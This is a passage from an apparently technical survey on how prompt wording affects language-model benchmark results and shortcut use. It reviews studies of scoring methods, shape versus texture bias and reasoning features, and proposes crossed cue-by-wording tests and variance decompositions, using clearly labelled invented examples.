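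The scoring method may have inflated these figures. Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model gave it a higher probability than the other valid options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared this kind of scoring with a language model that read the written answers and judged them. They used 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 1.7 is more likely.)

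Average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the template determined whether the model got the question right.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and one demanded only a letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts:

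| Model | Simple question | Expert method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

Models that score close to 100% have little room to improve with different wording, but the two small models had plenty of room and their scores also changed little. On a separate test of 77 questions, the small Llama model's accuracy ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% depending on the wording. That difference disappeared on the larger set, so a large wording effect in a small sample may be noise.

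Other recent tests find wording effects. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing a set of maths problems lowered the accuracy of ten models by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Since every model got worse, the drop may also have other causes, such as some paraphrases being harder or less clear, or the models having seen the original problems in training. Turning on reasoning made the loss slightly larger for one small Qwen3 model and slightly smaller for another.

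*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family.

Wording can also matter when there is no right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored how novel the creature was. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Its score changed the most of all the models tested, and the average for each rewording came from only ten responses.

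None of these tests measures how wording affects the use of a cue. That requires a conflict set.

### Shape, texture and the instruction

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They asked vision-language models which of 16 categories best described each picture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either feature:

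shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

LLaVA-NeXT 7B, for example, named the shape in 48.9% of the pictures, the texture in 33.7% and neither in the rest. Its shape bias, the share of shape and texture answers that named the shape, was therefore 48.9 / 82.6, or 59.2%.

People nearly always classify images by shape, so shape can serve as the core feature and texture as the cue. The researchers tried to change the models' choices with prompts such as "Identify the primary texture in the image." They also had another language model rewrite the instruction repeatedly, using the resulting shape bias as feedback.

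| Who or what answered | Condition | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | Neutral instruction | 96% |
| People | Told to ignore shape | about 70% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | No prompt | 22% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures to category names | about 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Five neutral prompts | 59.2% to 60.2% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Neutral prompt | 68.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Prompts favouring texture or shape | 49% to 72% |
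| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Altered pictures | 6.1% to 91.7% |

The range from 49% to 72% is evidence that InternVL's image vectors contain both shape and texture. The encoder doesn't see the prompt, so the language model receives the same vectors whatever the instruction. If those vectors contained only shape, no instruction could make the model name more textures correctly. The share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture barely changed, so the prompts mostly replaced shape answers with texture answers instead of causing other mistakes.

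With the neutral prompt, LLaVA-NeXT usually put almost all its probability on one option, and its two most likely options covered both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the language model effectively discards one of the two features. The prompt experiments suggest that which one it discards depends partly on the instruction.

The wording of the prompt had limited influence, as did the trained vectors that Fu and colleagues placed in front of their questions. Prompts could lower InternVL's shape bias by about 19 points but raise it by only about 4. Altering the pictures had a much larger effect. Adding noise, which hides texture, raised the shape bias to 91.7%, and cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them lowered it to 6.1%. But these changes partly destroy one feature, so they don't measure the model's preference when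 both features are clear. The researchers also searched for the strongest prompts on the test pictures themselves, so prompts might shift the bias less on new pictures, although a better search could find prompts that shift it more.

Neutral prompts changed LLaVA-NeXT's shape bias by only 1 point. Asking for the texture does more than reword the question, because it changes which answer is right. InternVL's 23-point range therefore shows how far the model can follow a request to use a different feature, not how much its ordinary answers depend on phrasing.

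### Asking for a quick method

Instructions can also change how a model does arithmetic. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five language models use quick methods, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34. The paper calls these valid methods shortcuts, but using them isn't shortcut learning.

The benchmark has 4,800 problems. Each problem that suits a quick method has a matching version that suits it only partly and a control that doesn't suit it. The researchers used three prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response used a quick method. These are the rates for suitable problems with four-digit numbers:

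| Instruction | Responses with a quick method |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 20% to 39% |
| Use intuition, number sense and estimation | 68% to 86% |
| Calculate digit by digit, without shortcuts | at most 9% |

A model that rarely uses a quick method when told to reason step by step may still be able to use it. But the three prompts call for different methods, so the results show that models follow instructions, not that they are sensitive to phrasing. The judge also evaluated only the written response, which may not match how the model found the answer.

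Encouraging quick methods helped only some of the models. With eight-digit numbers, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on suitable problems by 15 points. Across all number lengths, Qwen3 8B's accuracy barely changed on suitable problems but fell by 8 to 10 points on the other two kinds. The control problems work somewhat like a conflict set, since they show when a model applies a quick method that doesn't fit. Models were also poor at predicting when a quick method would help. GPT-4o-mini predicted that one would help on every problem, including the controls.

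### Does an internal feature depend on the wording?

A feature inside a model may also depend on a prompt's wording, especially if researchers found it by comparing two prompts that differ in phrasing and format.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features linked to step-by-step reasoning. They ran models on school maths problems with two prompts, one asking for written steps and one for a direct answer. They split the activations at the first generated token into component features and picked those that differed most between the prompts. Strengthening one of these features at the first token raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with the direct prompt from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% with the step-by-step prompt.

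The next experiment tested whether the feature only tracked phrasing. Prompts such as "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" also activated it, sometimes more strongly than the step-by-step prompt did. Another prompt told the model to restate the problem using words such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without doing any calculations. It activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did. The feature therefore doesn't depend on one phrase or on the usual vocabulary of written steps.

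However, that last prompt also forbade reasoning, so the feature could represent a request to reason instead of the reasoning itself. He and colleagues found the feature at the first generated token, before the model had written any steps, and describe it as a signal for entering a reasoning mode. In a more direct test of the reasoning, suppressing 25 such features throughout Qwen3 4B's responses lowered its maths accuracy with the step-by-step prompt from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses did not get shorter.

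Researchers can check a shortcut's cue direction in the same way, by computing it with one wording and testing whether it separates prompts with and without the cue under other wordings. They can also steer along it under each wording. A direction that works only with the original wording may represent a mixture of the cue and the phrasing.

Such a mixture is plausible because wording leaves clear traces in activations. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared prompts with the same meaning in 11 language models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' activations grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Some of this growth may reflect larger activations in later layers, since the distance wasn't adjusted for their size.

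### Crossing the cue with the wording

To measure how much a shortcut depends on wording, researchers can test each question with and without a conflicting cue under several wordings. For wording w, the accuracy drop is

D_w = accuracy without the cue − accuracy with a conflicting cue.

If a wording lowers both accuracies equally, the drop stays the same. The table gives invented results for two models that both score 80% without the cue under every wording:

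| Wording | Model A with the cue | Model A's drop | Model B with the cue | Model B's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20 points | 20% | 60 points |
| 2 | 58% | 22 points | 75% | 5 points |
| 3 | 62% | 18 points | 80% | 0 points |
| 4 | 59% | 21 points | 50% | 30 points |
| 5 | 61% | 19 points | 75% | 5 points |

Both models have an average drop of 20 points, but the standard deviation across wordings is about 1.6 points for model A and 25 for model B. Model A follows the cue under every wording, while model B hardly follows it under three of them. A study that used only wording 1 would still report a drop of 60 points for model B.

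Some variation between wordings is noise. Suppose each drop comes from a separate sample of 200 questions, and the cue changes 20% of the answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Each drop then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Model A's drops vary by less than that, so they give no evidence of a wording effect, while model B's vary by far more. Using the same questions under every wording makes the comparison more precise.

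The wordings also have to ask for the same thing without favouring an answer. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, study slanted instructions on purpose. For the same pair of sentences, one prompt stresses support, another contradiction and another missing information. They measure the shift towards label c as

P(answer c | prompt stressing c) − P(answer c | neutral prompt).

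A slant like this could look like the removal of a shortcut. A prompt that makes a model answer "doesn't follow" more often will raise its score on HANS conflict pairs but lower it on the other pairs, much as step-by-step prompts did for Llama 2 13B. A crossed test should therefore also include cases where the cue points to the right answer.

### Splitting the variance

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, provide a general way to separate the effect of wording from other variation. They divide the variance of a model's numerical answers into three parts:

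Var(v) = Var(E[v | T]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | T)] + E[Var(v | p)].

Here v is the answer, T is the user's intent, and p is the exact prompt. The first part comes from differences in intent, the second from different wordings of the same intent, and the third from repeated runs of the same prompt. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives these answers to two requests, each with two wordings and two runs:

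| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | 9, 11 | 11, 13 |
| Request B | 19, 21 | 21, 23 |

The averages for the two requests are 11 and 21, so intent contributes a variance of 25. Wording moves each average up or down by 1, which contributes a variance of 1, and repeated runs contribute another 1. Intent therefore accounts for 93% of the total variance of 27.

Kunievsky and Evans applied this to five Llama and Gemma models on 24 estimation tasks in areas such as travel and personal finance. Each task had 12 intents, which differed in a detail such as the user's income. To make ten wordings of each task, they translated prompts through a series of languages and back into English, then used GPT-4.1 to discard versions whose meaning had changed. People confirmed that the remaining versions largely kept the original meaning.

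Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models' answers and about 50% in the three larger models', which were also more sensitive to wording. Most of the variance in the smaller models was random, and neither intent nor wording affected their answers much. If variation between repeated runs is excluded, intent accounts for a larger share of the remaining variance in the smaller models than in the larger ones, but this doesn't mean the smaller models understood requests better.

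Variance doesn't make sense for answers such as A, B and C, which have no numerical values. For these, Kunievsky and Evans use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(v) = I(T; v) + I(p; v | T) + H(v | T, p).

The terms on the right are the uncertainty that intent removes, the further uncertainty that wording removes and the uncertainty that remains.

The crossed test replaces the intent with the presence or absence of the cue. Let m_w be the average of the two accuracies under wording w, and let D̄ be the average drop. The variance of all the accuracies in the test is then

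D̄²/4 + Var(m_w) + Var(D_w)/4.

The first term is the average effect of the cue, and the second is the effect of wording on overall accuracy. The third is the interaction, which measures how much the cue's effect depends on the wording. The divisor for each variance here is the number of wordings, while the divisor for the standard deviations above is that number minus one.

| | Average effect of the cue | Wording overall | Interaction | Total |
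|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 (99%) | 0.5 (0.5%) | 0.5 (0.5%) | 101 |
| Model B | 100 (28%) | 127.5 (36%) | 127.5 (36%) | 355 |

The last two terms are equal only because both models always score 80% without the cue. A wording that changed accuracy equally with and without the cue would add to the second term but not to the third. So only the third term, the interaction, shows whether a shortcut depends on the wording.

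The result also depends on what researchers measure. Liu and Chu split the variance of the raw score that a model gives to the right answer. In all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the prompt template explained more of this variance than the question did. But a template can change every option's score without changing the answer. If one template gives A and B scores of 5 and 3 and another gives them 9 and 7, the model chooses A both times. Splitting the variance of the difference between the scores, or of accuracy, would avoid this problem.

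### From a stable drop to an origin

A stable drop such as model A's shows that the shortcut doesn't depend on the differences between the wordings tested. It may still depend on something they share, such as a multiple-choice format.

A stable drop also doesn't show that the shortcut came from pretraining. BERT learned its word-overlap shortcut during fine-tuning on MNLI, where its input was only pairs of sentences, with no instruction that could be reworded. Conversely, a shortcut from pretraining can depend on the format of the prompt. The Mistral base model described earlier showed almost no certainty effect until the prompt included a few unrelated questions in the same format.

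To find where a shortcut acts and when the model acquired it, researchers need further comparisons. One possible procedure is:

1. Check the scoring by having people or another model read a sample of answers under each wording. If the drop disappears when they correct the scoring, the model wasn't using a shortcut.
2. Cross the cue with several neutral wordings, keeping the questions and answer options the same. If no wording produces a drop larger than noise, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the cue.
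3. Compare the drops. If they vary by more than noise, change one phrase at a time on new questions to find which phrase matters. Use a wording with a clear drop in the remaining steps, and limit the conclusions to that wording.
4. Repeat the test on the model's own base model, in a format that the base model can answer. A similar drop suggests that the shortcut was there before instruction tuning. If only the tuned model has a drop, later training made the difference, but the base model may already have encoded some susceptibility, which a probe can check for.
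5. Train a probe to predict the right answer from activations on questions where the cue is uninformative, then test it on conflicting cases with new wordings. If the probe is right where the model is wrong, the representation contained the information. A failed probe leaves the question open.
6. Compare the drop with written steps turned off and on. If it is just as large without them, the shortcut doesn't need written reasoning. If it appears only with them, edit individual steps to see which ones change the answer.

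The last step should compare drops in accuracy because turning off reasoning can also make a model less accurate in general. Ku found that turning it off lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by up to 8 points on the law school test, which had no planted cues.

Suppose model A's base model has a similar drop, a probe recovers the right answer in conflicting cases, and the drop is just as large without written steps. Then the shortcut probably comes from pretraining and acts where the model turns its representation into an answer. If the base model had no drop and the other results were the same, the shortcut would still act there, but later training would be its more likely source.
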